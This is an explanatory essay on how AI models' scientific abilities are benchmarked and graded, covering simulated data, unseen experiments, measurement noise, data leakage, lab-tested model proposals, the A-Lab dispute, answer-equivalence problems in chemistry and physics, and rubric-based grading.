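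GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, GPT-5.2 4.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company, 16.0%. In a separate run with more computation, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 31.5%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT models to find weaknesses in the problems and make them harder. OpenAI expected this to put GPT models at a disadvantage, but a GPT model still scored highest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45.7% of the problems on every attempt. Some of those may be defective, as with BioMysteryBench's hardest questions.

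The models often identified a warning sign in the data but didn't change their analysis to address it. In a problem about a drug's effect over time, GPT-5.5 adjusted for when patients started treatment but did not account for how their test results influenced that timing. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a method that does. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours.

Simulated data contain only the complications that their programmers anticipated. A model could learn to handle all of them and still be misled by a mislabelled freezer box in a real laboratory. Li and Ho tell the models in their prompts that the data came from a real experiment, presumably to stop them treating the task as a puzzle with planted traps. Anthropic raises the same doubt about SciGym, another simulated laboratory, because nobody knows how closely performance in a simulation tracks performance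 on real data.

### Experiments the model has not seen

A developer can also describe a real experiment, withhold its result and ask a model to predict it. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 such tasks, written from papers published after March 2025. Half are in biology and a quarter each in chemistry and physics, covering 33 subfields. Some tasks are multiple-choice, some ask for a number and accept any value within a range that experts set, and some ask for a written prediction, which a judge model grades. The work cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time.

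The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Specialists who answered questions in their own subfields, three quarters of them with doctorates, averaged about 20%. Even these scores overstate predictive ability, because about 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice with three or four options. If each has one correct option, random guessing on those tasks would earn roughly 10% to 13% overall. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the same questions without the options, accuracy fell for nearly every family of models. Chemistry was the hardest subject, and specialists answered only 8.8% of its questions correctly.

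Experts and models both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The experts' ratings predicted their accuracy much better than the models' ratings did. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

A researcher could therefore act on an expert's confident prediction but not on a model's. However, because experts averaged 20% accuracy overall, the predictions they get right 80% of the time can make up at most about a fifth of the total. The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did, so a laboratory could ask an expert which questions are predictable and then ask a model for the predictions.

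Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Asking them to write their own background first usually lowered it. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### How measurement noise limits a score

Measurements vary when repeated, so even if every reference value is an honest result, there is a noise ceiling, which can be calculated from the repeated measurements.

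Suppose a laboratory measures the yields of 200 reactions twice. Write each measurement as X = T + E, where T is the true yield and E is a random error that has nothing to do with T or with the error in the other measurement. The two sets then share only the variation in T, so the correlation between them is

r(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely values spread. Somebody who knew every true yield would correlate with one set of measurements at

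r(T, X₁) = √[Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))]

which is the square root of the first value. If the two sets correlate at 0.81, the best attainable correlation with either of them is therefore √0.81, or 0.9. A model that reaches 0.85 has nearly hit the ceiling, and dividing 0.85 by 0.9 gives an estimated correlation of 0.94 with the true yields.

Averaging repeated measurements raises the ceiling because random errors partly cancel. With the average of three measurements as the reference, the ceiling is √[(3 × 0.81) / (1 + 2 × 0.81)], or about 0.96.

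The calculation fails if the errors are not independent. If an instrument always overestimates one kind of product, repeat measurements will share that error and agree with each other, so the formula will include the error in the true yield. A chemist who predicted every true yield exactly would then score below the calculated ceiling, and a model trained on that instrument's data could score above the chemist.

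Noise is easier to overlook when the reference is only success or failure. If a laboratory counts any yield above 5% as a success, a reaction whose true yield is 5% will succeed in about half of its runs, and no model can predict which ones. SciPredict's accepted ranges deal with noise in numerical answers, but experts have to choose the width of each range. The grader will reject sound predictions if a range is too narrow and accept careless ones if it is too wide.

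### When the model has already read the result

A correct prediction is weak evidence that a model understands the science if the result was in its training text. This problem, called leakage, is hard to rule out for benchmarks built from public data, such as *Crucible* (2026), whose 1,078 test tasks draw on 18 sources, including well-known collections of reaction yields.

Sehwag and colleagues chose recent papers to avoid testing models on results they had seen in training, and switched off web search so that models could not look up the answers. Using recent papers works only for a while, because developers train each new model on later text. Li and Ho published ten GeneBench-Pro problems, gave 50 to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and kept the rest private.

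*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) uses only unpublished reactions run by onepot AI, a company building an automated laboratory for making small molecules. It includes 80 reactions from each of eight common types, half of which had worked. Given the starting materials, target and conditions, models predicted whether each reaction would succeed. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the company's data.

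The simple formula beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. Claude Opus 5 did best on the eighth, which uses palladium to join nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. More reasoning time didn't help the models, and most of them predicted success too often, although the Claude models did not. The models had little trouble with the same laboratory's questions on molecular weights, ring counts and other basic properties, where the best score was 96.4%.

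Leakage is one possible reason why models look better on public chemistry questions than on these, but other factors could also affect the comparison. The formula was trained on the same laboratory's earlier results, so it could reflect local patterns, such as which reagents that laboratory handles badly. The language models did not have those results. A reaction may also have failed because of something missing from the prompt, such as an old bottle of catalyst.

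In another test, 12 models had to choose which of two versions of a reaction had worked, when the versions differed only in the catalyst. None did significantly better than chance. With only 95 pairs, the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the test would probably not have detected a model with a true accuracy of 57%.

Keeping the data private also means that outside chemists can't inspect the reactions and find mistakes, the way auditors found mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam.

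### Testing a model's own proposals

Leakage matters less when a model proposes an experiment that nobody has done. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported a test on improving cloning, run with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. In cloning, biologists join a gene to a plasmid, a ring of DNA, and put it into bacteria that copy it. The test measured how many correct clones, confirmed by sequencing, a method produced from a fixed amount of DNA, and used a standard commercial method as the baseline.

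GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to the DNA-joining step in each round. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and returned the best results to the model. The prompts stayed the same throughout so that the scientists couldn't steer the model. After five rounds and 44 variants, the model had a new way of joining DNA with two extra proteins. In a separate single round, it proposed 13 changes to the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria.

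The scientists measured each variant only once at this stage, which makes the top variant look better than it is. If none of the 44 variants had any effect and a single measurement was typically off by 30%, the best of them would still appear about two thirds better than the baseline by chance. When the scientists retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects than before. The strongest variant that held up came from the fifth round.

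In three independent repeats of the final versions, the new joining method gave a 2.6-fold improvement, the other step gave 36-fold, and both together gave 79-fold. The two gains mostly multiply, although OpenAI calls the combination additive. The measured 79-fold improvement is closer to their product, about 94, than to their sum, which is less than 39.

The scientists also ran the joining method without one or both of the new proteins. It did worse than the baseline with either protein alone and better only with both. This control makes it unlikely that the other changes to the procedure, such as those to its temperatures, explain the gain.

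Most of the 79-fold figure comes from a change in how the bacteria are handled, the simpler of the two discoveries. Other researchers had already described something similar. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes. The figure also applies to only one gene, one plasmid and one baseline.

A comparison with a robot shows why the baseline should be measured in the same run as the new method. The robot and the scientists each carried out the standard method and one of GPT-5's early variants. The variant was 2.39 times better than the standard method when the scientists ran both and 2.13 times better when the robot did, although the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies overall. Comparing the robot's variant with the scientists' baseline would have made the variant look much worse than the standard method.

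OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (June 2026) described a larger project with the company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked ones to test in Molecule.one's automated laboratory. The experiments supported three and disproved one. The model's ranking and the chemists had already removed nearly all the proposals, so three out of four is not the model's success rate.

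The most promising proposal concerned the Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen and works poorly for primary sulfonamides, a group of molecules common in medicines. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant. The laboratory ran 10,080 very small reactions over two rounds, comparing ten oxidants across many combinations of starting materials, and TEMPO stood out. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

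Tiny reactions can give misleading results, so chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand at normal scale. The yield rose in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight. If TEMPO made no difference, at least 11 of the 14 would improve by chance about 3% of the time, and eight or more doublings would be even less likely. The average yield of 25% is still low, and OpenAI adds that other laboratories have not yet reproduced the result.

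OpenAI calls the system near-autonomous, but the chemists did correct it. Their largest correction was to rule out a solvent that might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison and made them look worse than they were. In both projects, OpenAI was testing its own model and chose what to publish. The repeats and controls make the results credible, but they don't show how many similar projects failed.

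### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Robots mixed and heated powders to make solids that calculations had predicted, and software decided whether each attempt had worked. The paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

The software relied on X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles, which depend on how the atoms are arranged. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern a proposed structure should give, then adjusts details of the structure until the pattern matches the measurement as closely as possible. A good match shows that the structure could explain the data, but a different structure might explain the data equally well.

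Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 samples that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, they found at least one of these problems in 35:

| Problem | Samples (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
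| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns the difference between ordered and disordered crystals. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy fixed positions in a repeating arrangement. In known mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The ordered form should produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern doesn't have them.

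The spacing of the atoms supports the critics' reading. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in a random mixture the width changes in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. In a random mixture of that width, nickel would make up (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172), or about 26%, of the metal atoms. The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, or 25%, so the sample was almost certainly the familiar random mixture.

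Sometimes a measurement can't show which answer is right. One of the A-Lab's targets contained lead, tin and antimony, and its ordered and disordered forms have almost identical calculated patterns. This is because tin and antimony atoms differ by a single electron, so they scatter X-rays nearly equally. Leeman and colleagues argue that the A-Lab should have assumed it had made the known, disordered material, a relative of the pigment Naples Yellow, unless another technique showed otherwise. Their own analysis was limited because they had to convert graphs in the published paper back into numbers, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive.

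Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, responded to early criticism in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

The group later reanalysed the patterns by hand. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *Author Correction* that the software was right about 36 of 40 claimed successes and that X-ray diffraction alone isn't enough to judge the other four. They removed another compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. They also changed the article to explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science.

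The Berkeley group and its critics may be counting different things. A sample with the right elements in the right proportions but with its atoms in random positions could count as a successful synthesis for the Berkeley group and as a long-known material for Leeman and colleagues, even if both sides agreed on every peak.

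## How does a grader recognise a correct answer written another way?

The Berkeley group and its critics disagreed partly about which differences between two materials matter. A similar question comes up when a model's reply doesn't exactly match the reference answer. If the reference is 68 milligrams and the reply is 0.068 grams, a program that compares the text will mark the correct reply wrong. The problem affects even answers with a definite form, such as a number, a formula, a molecule or a synthesis route.

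### Numbers, tolerances and signs

Most grading programs accept a number that is close enough to the reference. An absolute tolerance limits the difference itself, and a relative tolerance limits the difference as a fraction of the reference.

An absolute tolerance fails for very small quantities. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 350 chemistry calculations. One reference answer was 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and a Gemma model answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴. That is about 1,000 times too large, but almost any absolute tolerance would accept it because the two numbers differ by less than 10⁻²³.

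The error that a relative tolerance allows depends on how the quantity is expressed. Ten per cent of 25 °C is 2.5 degrees, but ten per cent of the same temperature in kelvin, 298 K, is about 30 degrees. A 10% tolerance on a pH of 7 accepts anything from 6.3 to 7.7, so the hydrogen ion concentration can be up to five times too high or too low. An equilibrium constant depends exponentially on free energy, so at 25 °C a 5% error in a free energy of 34.2 kJ per mole changes the constant by a factor of two. A grader with a 5% tolerance would therefore accept the energy but reject the constant calculated from it.

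Xie and colleagues graded every reply in two ways. One program compared the numbers directly, taking account of how many decimal places the reference had. The other was xVerify, a small language model trained to judge whether a reply matches a reference. They call xVerify the strict method, yet several strong models scored higher with it. Grok 4's score rose from 43.3% to 46.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 38.4% to 42.7%, while a weaker Llama model's fell from 18.8% to 17.8%.

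Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to self-correction, with capable models retracing their steps and fixing their mistakes. The experiment doesn't support this, because xVerify graded finished replies and no model saw the verdicts. The gains more probably arise because xVerify accepts some correct answers that the direct comparison rejects, along with some wrong ones.

It can be hard to tell a correct answer written another way from a wrong one, as a reply that xVerify accepted shows. The question asked for the free energy linked to splitting a pair of proteins. The reference was 34.2, and Grok 4 answered −34.2. If the unit is kilojoules per mole, the positive value gives an equilibrium constant of about 10⁻⁶ for splitting, so the proteins mostly stay together. The negative value describes the reverse process, joining. Xie and colleagues treat the two answers as equivalent, but a free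 energy of −34.2 for splitting would mean that the pair falls apart.

They also varied the tolerance. Scores were fairly stable at tolerances below about 2%, then rose steeply. Grok-3 went from about 38% to 68%, and o3 passed 80% at the loosest setting. Rounding rarely changes an answer by more than 2%, so much of the later rise probably came from accepting wrong answers. The models' ranking changed little, which suggests that tolerance matters less for comparing models than for estimating how often each is right.

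QCBench avoids most unit problems by telling the model which unit to use and comparing only the numbers. A model that gives a correct value in another unit still loses the point.

### Formulas that look different

In a problem from the physics benchmark PHYBench, three identical balls sit on a smooth table with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18, so the two are equal. PHYBench's grader, which measures how many edits separate two expressions, gave the reply a score of zero.

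A program can avoid this mistake by putting numbers into both expressions. With P = 1, each gives 0.1361. If they agree at several random values of every variable, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Algebra software can also subtract one expression from the other and check that the result simplifies to zero.

Neither method works when two answers agree only under the conditions in the question. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a polymer, modelled as a chain of n links of length ℓ, when the distance x between the ends is small. The reference is 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where E(0) is the chain's kinetic energy at zero extension. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same expression with a minus sign and an extra factor of exp(3x²/2n²ℓ²). The minus sign means the force pulls the ends together. The extra factor is only 1.015 when x is a tenth of the chain's full length,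 but about 4.5 when the chain is fully stretched. The grader marked the reply wrong, but a physicist would accept it, since the question concerns small distances and describes the force as an attraction.

### The physics audit

Both examples come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit that Yale University led in September 2026. It separates model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors more clearly than any comparable study in chemistry or biology.

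On four benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions on which the original grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics). It had only one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, so it might have answered some of those questions correctly with more attempts. Physics PhD students read the question, the reference answer, the model's reply and a preliminary AI-written review, then assigned one cause to each failure.

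| Benchmark | Failures audited | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The first three benchmarks draw on public exercises and examinations, and the model was not at fault in 148 of their 152 audited failures. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where fixed rules decide whether two answers match. UGPhysics and HLE-Physics use a judge model and had only seven grader errors among 120 failures. Judge models therefore seem much better than fixed rules at recognising equivalent answers, but an audit of rejected replies can't show how many wrong answers they accept.

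A lenient judge might accept some of GPT-5.6 Sol's real mistakes. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly worked out as 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts, it then added their reciprocals and gave about 0.09 instead of 192.

After the auditors dropped flawed questions and graded new replies with a common judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. These scores are equivalent to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the whole rise came from removing questions that the model had failed. On PRISM-Physics, its score rose from the equivalent of 13 correct answers out of 100 to 70 out of 74, mostly because of better grading.

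Removing failed questions raises a score whether or not the questions are defective, so the HLE-Physics result depends on the reviewers' judgment of those 86 questions. The auditors did not review the 252 questions in the four sets that the model had apparently answered correctly, so some undeserved points may remain, as with HLE-Verified.

The AI-written reviews may also have influenced the students. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on the cause of the failure in 71% of cases. But in 34 of the 56 disagreements, neither blamed the model, and they differed only over whether the question or the grader was at fault. Even if the model was at fault in the other 22, at least 216 of the 250 audited failures (86%) would still be benchmark or grader errors.

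The evidence from two further benchmarks doesn't depend on which questions the model failed. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, specialists reviewed all 50 questions and found faults in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the specialists had no access to the official reference answers and worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before any repairs, compared with 32.3% in the official grading of all 70.

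Many repairs only added a missing assumption. One CritPt question about an energy didn't specify which of two common conventions it used, and the two give values that differ by a factor of four. Repairs like this are easy to defend, although each question had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools.

The audit is a reason to distrust low scores on chemistry and biology calculation benchmarks until somebody has read the rejected answers, but its percentages don't carry over to those subjects. The 86 flawed questions make up 43% of HLE-Physics. Estimates of wrong or disputed chemistry and biology answers in the same exam are lower, at 18% to 29%, but the physics figure also counts vague questions and missing assumptions.

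The method would also be harder to apply in chemistry and biology. A physicist can often derive the answer from the question alone, but deciding which of two chemical products forms, or whether a cell needs a gene, usually takes published evidence or an experiment, so reviewers in these fields would probably leave more cases unresolved. A high score on well-defined questions doesn't show that a model can do research. The auditors also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none.

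### Molecules written as text

In chemistry, the same molecule can be written as several SMILES strings. Benzanilide, for example, can be written as `O=C(Nc1ccccc1)c1ccccc1` or `c1ccccc1NC(=O)c1ccccc1`. Software mostly solves this problem by converting both strings into the same standard form, called canonical SMILES.

The program first turns the string into a network of atoms and bonds, where the writing order no longer matters. It then ranks the atoms. In propanol, written `CCCO` or `OCCC`, the two middle carbons look alike at first because each is bonded to two hydrogens and two other atoms. Comparing their neighbours separates them, since only one is next to the oxygen. Atoms that still tie are usually interchangeable, and the program orders them by a fixed rule. Finally, it writes a new string in an order set by the ranking, so both versions of propanol come out the same. Different programs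 use different ranking rules, so a grader has to convert the reply and the reference with the same software.

Three kinds of difference remain difficult:

- Stereochemistry is the arrangement of atoms in space. SMILES marks the two mirror-image forms of a molecule with `@` and `@@`, but the meaning depends on the order in which the neighbouring atoms appear. `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` are therefore the same form of alanine, which canonical SMILES will confirm. If the reply omits the mark, as in `CC(N)C(=O)O`, the grader has to decide whether an incomplete answer earns the point.
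- Tautomers are forms of a molecule that convert into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. `Oc1ccccn1` and `O=c1cccc[nH]1` are two forms of one substance, and a chemist can't normally keep them in separate bottles. Their canonical SMILES differ because their bonds differ. Software can convert tautomers to one chosen form, but some conversion rules also erase the handedness of nearby carbon atoms.
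- Salts contain an extra ion. A program can remove the sodium from sodium benzoate, add a hydrogen and find that it matches benzoic acid. This is reasonable if the question is about the acid's structure, but a mole of the salt weighs 18% more than a mole of the acid, so the difference matters in a recipe.

Similarity scores can't replace the identity check. Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026), in *When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, used a common similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, to look for overlaps between a test set and their training data. Fourteen test molecules scored exactly 1 against a training molecule with different stereochemistry.

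### One molecule, several routes

Chemists plan a synthesis by retrosynthesis, working backwards from the target to simpler molecules until they reach ones they can buy. A single step can have several right answers. To make benzanilide, a chemist can join aniline to benzoic acid or to benzoyl chloride. The test prompt in *SureRoute* (2026) uses this case to show models that one target can have two answers.

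The usual benchmark, USPTO-50K, has about 5,000 test reactions from US patents and generally records one set of starting materials for each product. Top-K accuracy measures how often that set appears among a model's first K suggestions. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) still counts a prediction as correct only if its canonical SMILES exactly match the recorded set. If the patent used benzoic acid, a model that suggests benzoyl chloride instead gets no credit. Comparing only the largest starting material, another common measure, would also reject the chloride, because each compound is the largest in its set.

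*DeepRetro* (2025) reports that language models may propose valid steps that reach the right key intermediate from different starting materials. A grader can measure round-trip accuracy by giving the suggested starting materials to a program that predicts reactions and checking whether it returns the target. This allows several right answers, but any mistakes the program makes will affect the grade.

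Zagribelnyy and colleagues presented a third approach, ChemCensor, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It scores a proposed reaction from 0 to 5 according to how well published reactions support it:

1. The program identifies the reaction centre, meaning the atoms whose bonds change. For benzanilide from benzoyl chloride, these are the carbon that loses chlorine, the chlorine, and the nitrogen that joins the carbon.
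2. It searches 1.4 million reactions from US patents for the same change. The narrowest search covers the changing atoms and their immediate surroundings. Wider searches take in atoms several bonds away, including rings and the groups attached to them.
3. It checks whether chemists have carried out the reaction with the same other groups present. If the aniline also had a free OH group, for example, the benzoyl chloride might react there instead.
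4. It gives a higher score the wider the surroundings that a precedent matches, and zero if it finds no support.

In one example, the recorded reaction uses palladium to join two fragments, one carrying a bromine atom. Another program suggested the same reaction with chlorine in place of bromine, and also a different reaction that forms an amide bond. Exact matching rejects both suggestions. ChemCensor gave the recorded reaction a score of 5 and each alternative a 2. The patent that contains the recorded reaction also contains a chlorine version on a nearly identical molecule, so at least the chlorine suggestion was reasonable.

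### How the rankings change

Zagribelnyy and colleagues tested models on USPTO-50K and on 100 new drug-like molecules designed by software. They asked each model for 15 answers per molecule. The "best" columns below use the highest-scoring answer for each molecule, and the "ten" columns average ten different answers, counting each missing answer as zero. The results for Grok and Gemini cover only the new molecules, because the larger test was too slow or exceeded usage limits.

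| Model | USPTO-50K, best | USPTO-50K, ten | New molecules, best | New molecules, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetroDFM-R | 4.35 | 0.47 | 1.52 | 0.21 |
| NatureLM | 3.99 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.37 | 0.58 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.31 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4.1 | – | – | 1.75 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 1.80 | 0.42 |

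A different model leads each column. RetroDFM-R, a chemistry model, scores highest on USPTO-50K when only the best answer counts, but does worse on the average of ten answers. Its average of 0.47 means a total of 4.7 points per molecule, of which its best answer supplies 4.35. Claude Sonnet 4.5 totals 5.8 points, of which its best answer supplies 3.37, so it offers more alternatives. A chemist who wants one route might prefer RetroDFM-R, but might prefer Claude if the first route has failed.

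All the models with results on both sets scored much lower on the new molecules. They may have memorised some USPTO-50K reactions, but ChemCensor also makes that test easier because the recorded answers come from the same body of patents as its database. A model that reproduces a recorded answer should therefore get a high score automatically. New molecules are less likely to resemble anything in the patents.

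Conventional retrosynthesis programs still scored higher than the language models. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis* reports that the two tend to suggest different reactions, so a chemist could benefit from using both. Zagribelnyy and colleagues work for the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, and the models they trained came first or second among the language models on most measures.

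### Plausible but unworkable

A ChemCensor score shows that chemists have run a similar reaction, but the proposed one may still fail. The failed reactions at the company onepot AI, for example, all belonged to common types. The patent database records successes, so the program can't learn from failed attempts. The score also doesn't account for yield, temperature or solvent.

Conversely, a reaction that nobody has reported gets zero even if it works. Zagribelnyy and colleagues also built a version of the database with 4.8 million reactions by adding a commercial collection. A proposal that scores zero with the smaller database could pass with the larger one.

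Full routes add another difficulty because one failed step blocks everything after it. ChemCensor scores a whole route by the proportion of steps that pass, weighted by their scores, so a five-step route with one impossible step could still score well. *Models Matter* (2023) found that programs with high scores on single steps did not necessarily find more complete routes, and recommended testing them inside a full planning system.

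A route that leads back to materials a chemist can buy can still include a reaction that doesn't work, so *ReTRACE* (2026) audits finished routes with programmed checks of the structures and a language model instructed to look for faults. *SureRoute* checks whether each step has a precedent and a sensible mechanism, and whether the reagent would react at the intended place, then ranks risky routes lower. For benzanilide, such a system could keep both routes but rank the one from benzoyl chloride lower if the target had a second group that might react with the chloride.

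## How far can the grading of open-ended answers be trusted?

A grader can compare a synthesis route with published reactions, but many scientific requests have no definite answer. Someone who asks whether a mouse experiment justifies developing a drug wants a judgment with reasons, and two good replies may share few sentences. Benchmark developers usually score such replies with a rubric, which a judge model usually applies because experts can't read thousands of long answers quickly or cheaply.

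### From a rubric to a score

In June 2026, OpenAI released LifeSciBench, a benchmark of 750 research tasks in biology and drug development. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe how 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience wrote the tasks and their rubrics. Each criterion had to cover a single claim, calculation or decision that a grader could judge from the answer alone. Other experts reviewed every task at least twice and checked that the rubric required only what the question asked for. The benchmark has 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task.

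One task concerns PILRA, a protein on immune cells. People with a less active variant of it have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, so an antibody that blocks PILRA might work as a drug. To test the idea, researchers put human microglia, the brain's immune cells, into mice with Alzheimer's-like plaques and a weakened immune system. Blocking PILRA reduced inflammation in the brain. The model has to say whether this is enough proof of concept and explain the experiment's main limitations. This is the full rubric in simpler words:

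| What the answer should point out | Points |
|---|---|
| The mice lack normal immune cells outside the brain | 5 |
| The mice don't fully reproduce the inflammation of Alzheimer's disease | 5 |
| The experiment is biased towards effects on microglia | 9 |
| It only partly reproduces how neurons and microglia interact | 8 |
| It ignores PILRA's role in restraining inflammation outside the brain | 9 |
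| It misses PILRA's role in limiting the activity of several types of white blood cell | 4 |
| It misses PILRA's indirect effect on T cells | 4 |
| It can't show which doses would be both safe and effective | 9 |
| It can't show how much antibody would bind to PILRA outside the brain and never reach it | 9 |
| It misses that blocking PILRA may have opposite effects inside and outside the brain | 5 |
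| The evidence is not sufficient proof of concept | 5 |

The grader judges each criterion separately, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points, which here means 51 of 72. Half of the points depend on what happens outside the brain, so an answer that overlooked this would fail. The conclusion is worth only five points, so an answer that listed every limitation and then wrongly called the evidence sufficient would earn 67 points, or 93%.

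| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, earned at least half of the points on average on 109 tasks but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts at them. There were 171 tasks that no model passed, and only an audit of their rubrics could show how many of these tasks are hard and how many are faulty.

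GPT-Rosalind also did worse when the answer had to be a number, passing 14.8% of those tasks compared with 57.7% of tasks about applying laboratory findings to patients. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) suggests that part of the gap may come from stricter grading of exact answers. Grading prose too leniently would produce the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues describe a check of the grader in which independent experts scored a sample of answers with the same rubrics. They list the measures they used to compare the experts' scores with the automated ones, including the rate of agreement on passes and fails. But they publish no values for these measures and do not name the grader, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how accurate the 36.1% is. They also report approval rates above 96% from 453 outside experts, but those experts were rating the quality of the tasks, not the grading.

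### Ten points, seven to pass

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier OpenAI benchmark with a simpler rubric. Its research track has 60 public questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each meant to take a PhD scientist at least three to five hours. Each rubric has ten points, and an answer needs at least seven to count as a success. The judge model, GPT-5, reads the answer and the rubric and returns a single total, so a chemist who disagrees with a total of 6 may not be able to tell on which items the answer lost points.

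The first scores, from December 2025, are now out of date. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first place, succeeding on 25% of the questions, averaged over 30 attempts each. The developers had discarded or rewritten questions on which OpenAI's own models scored highly. This kind of filter tends to keep faulty questions along with hard ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) shows part of a marked answer. The question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped dye molecule, affects its properties, and how chemists can make such changes. Most rubric items allow half marks. The answer received 2.5 of the six points shown: one for explaining the limits of the traditional synthesis, half a point each for its treatment of magnetic measurements, electrochemistry and light absorption,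 and none for the new synthesis or the molecule's reactivity.

The answer is fluent and much of it is standard chemistry, but it is general. To earn the point for the synthesis, it had to describe a method that uses sulfur compounds called thiolates and explain how the size of the accompanying metal ion affects the result. The question mentions neither thiolates nor metal ions, and the models could not search the web, so the item tests whether a model knows this particular method or can work it out.

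Wang and colleagues write that the model's judgments did not differ meaningfully from human judgments, but they give no figures. They expect the research track to have a lower noise ceiling than the benchmark's short-answer questions.

### Software for exact answers, a judge for the rest

*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) leaves less for the judge model to decide. Its chemistry problems consist of linked subquestions, each with its own rubric. Software marks structures, equations and numbers, and can recognise the same molecule written in two ways. The judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, marks explanations point by point and must give evidence and a confidence level for each verdict. People review the low-confidence verdicts.

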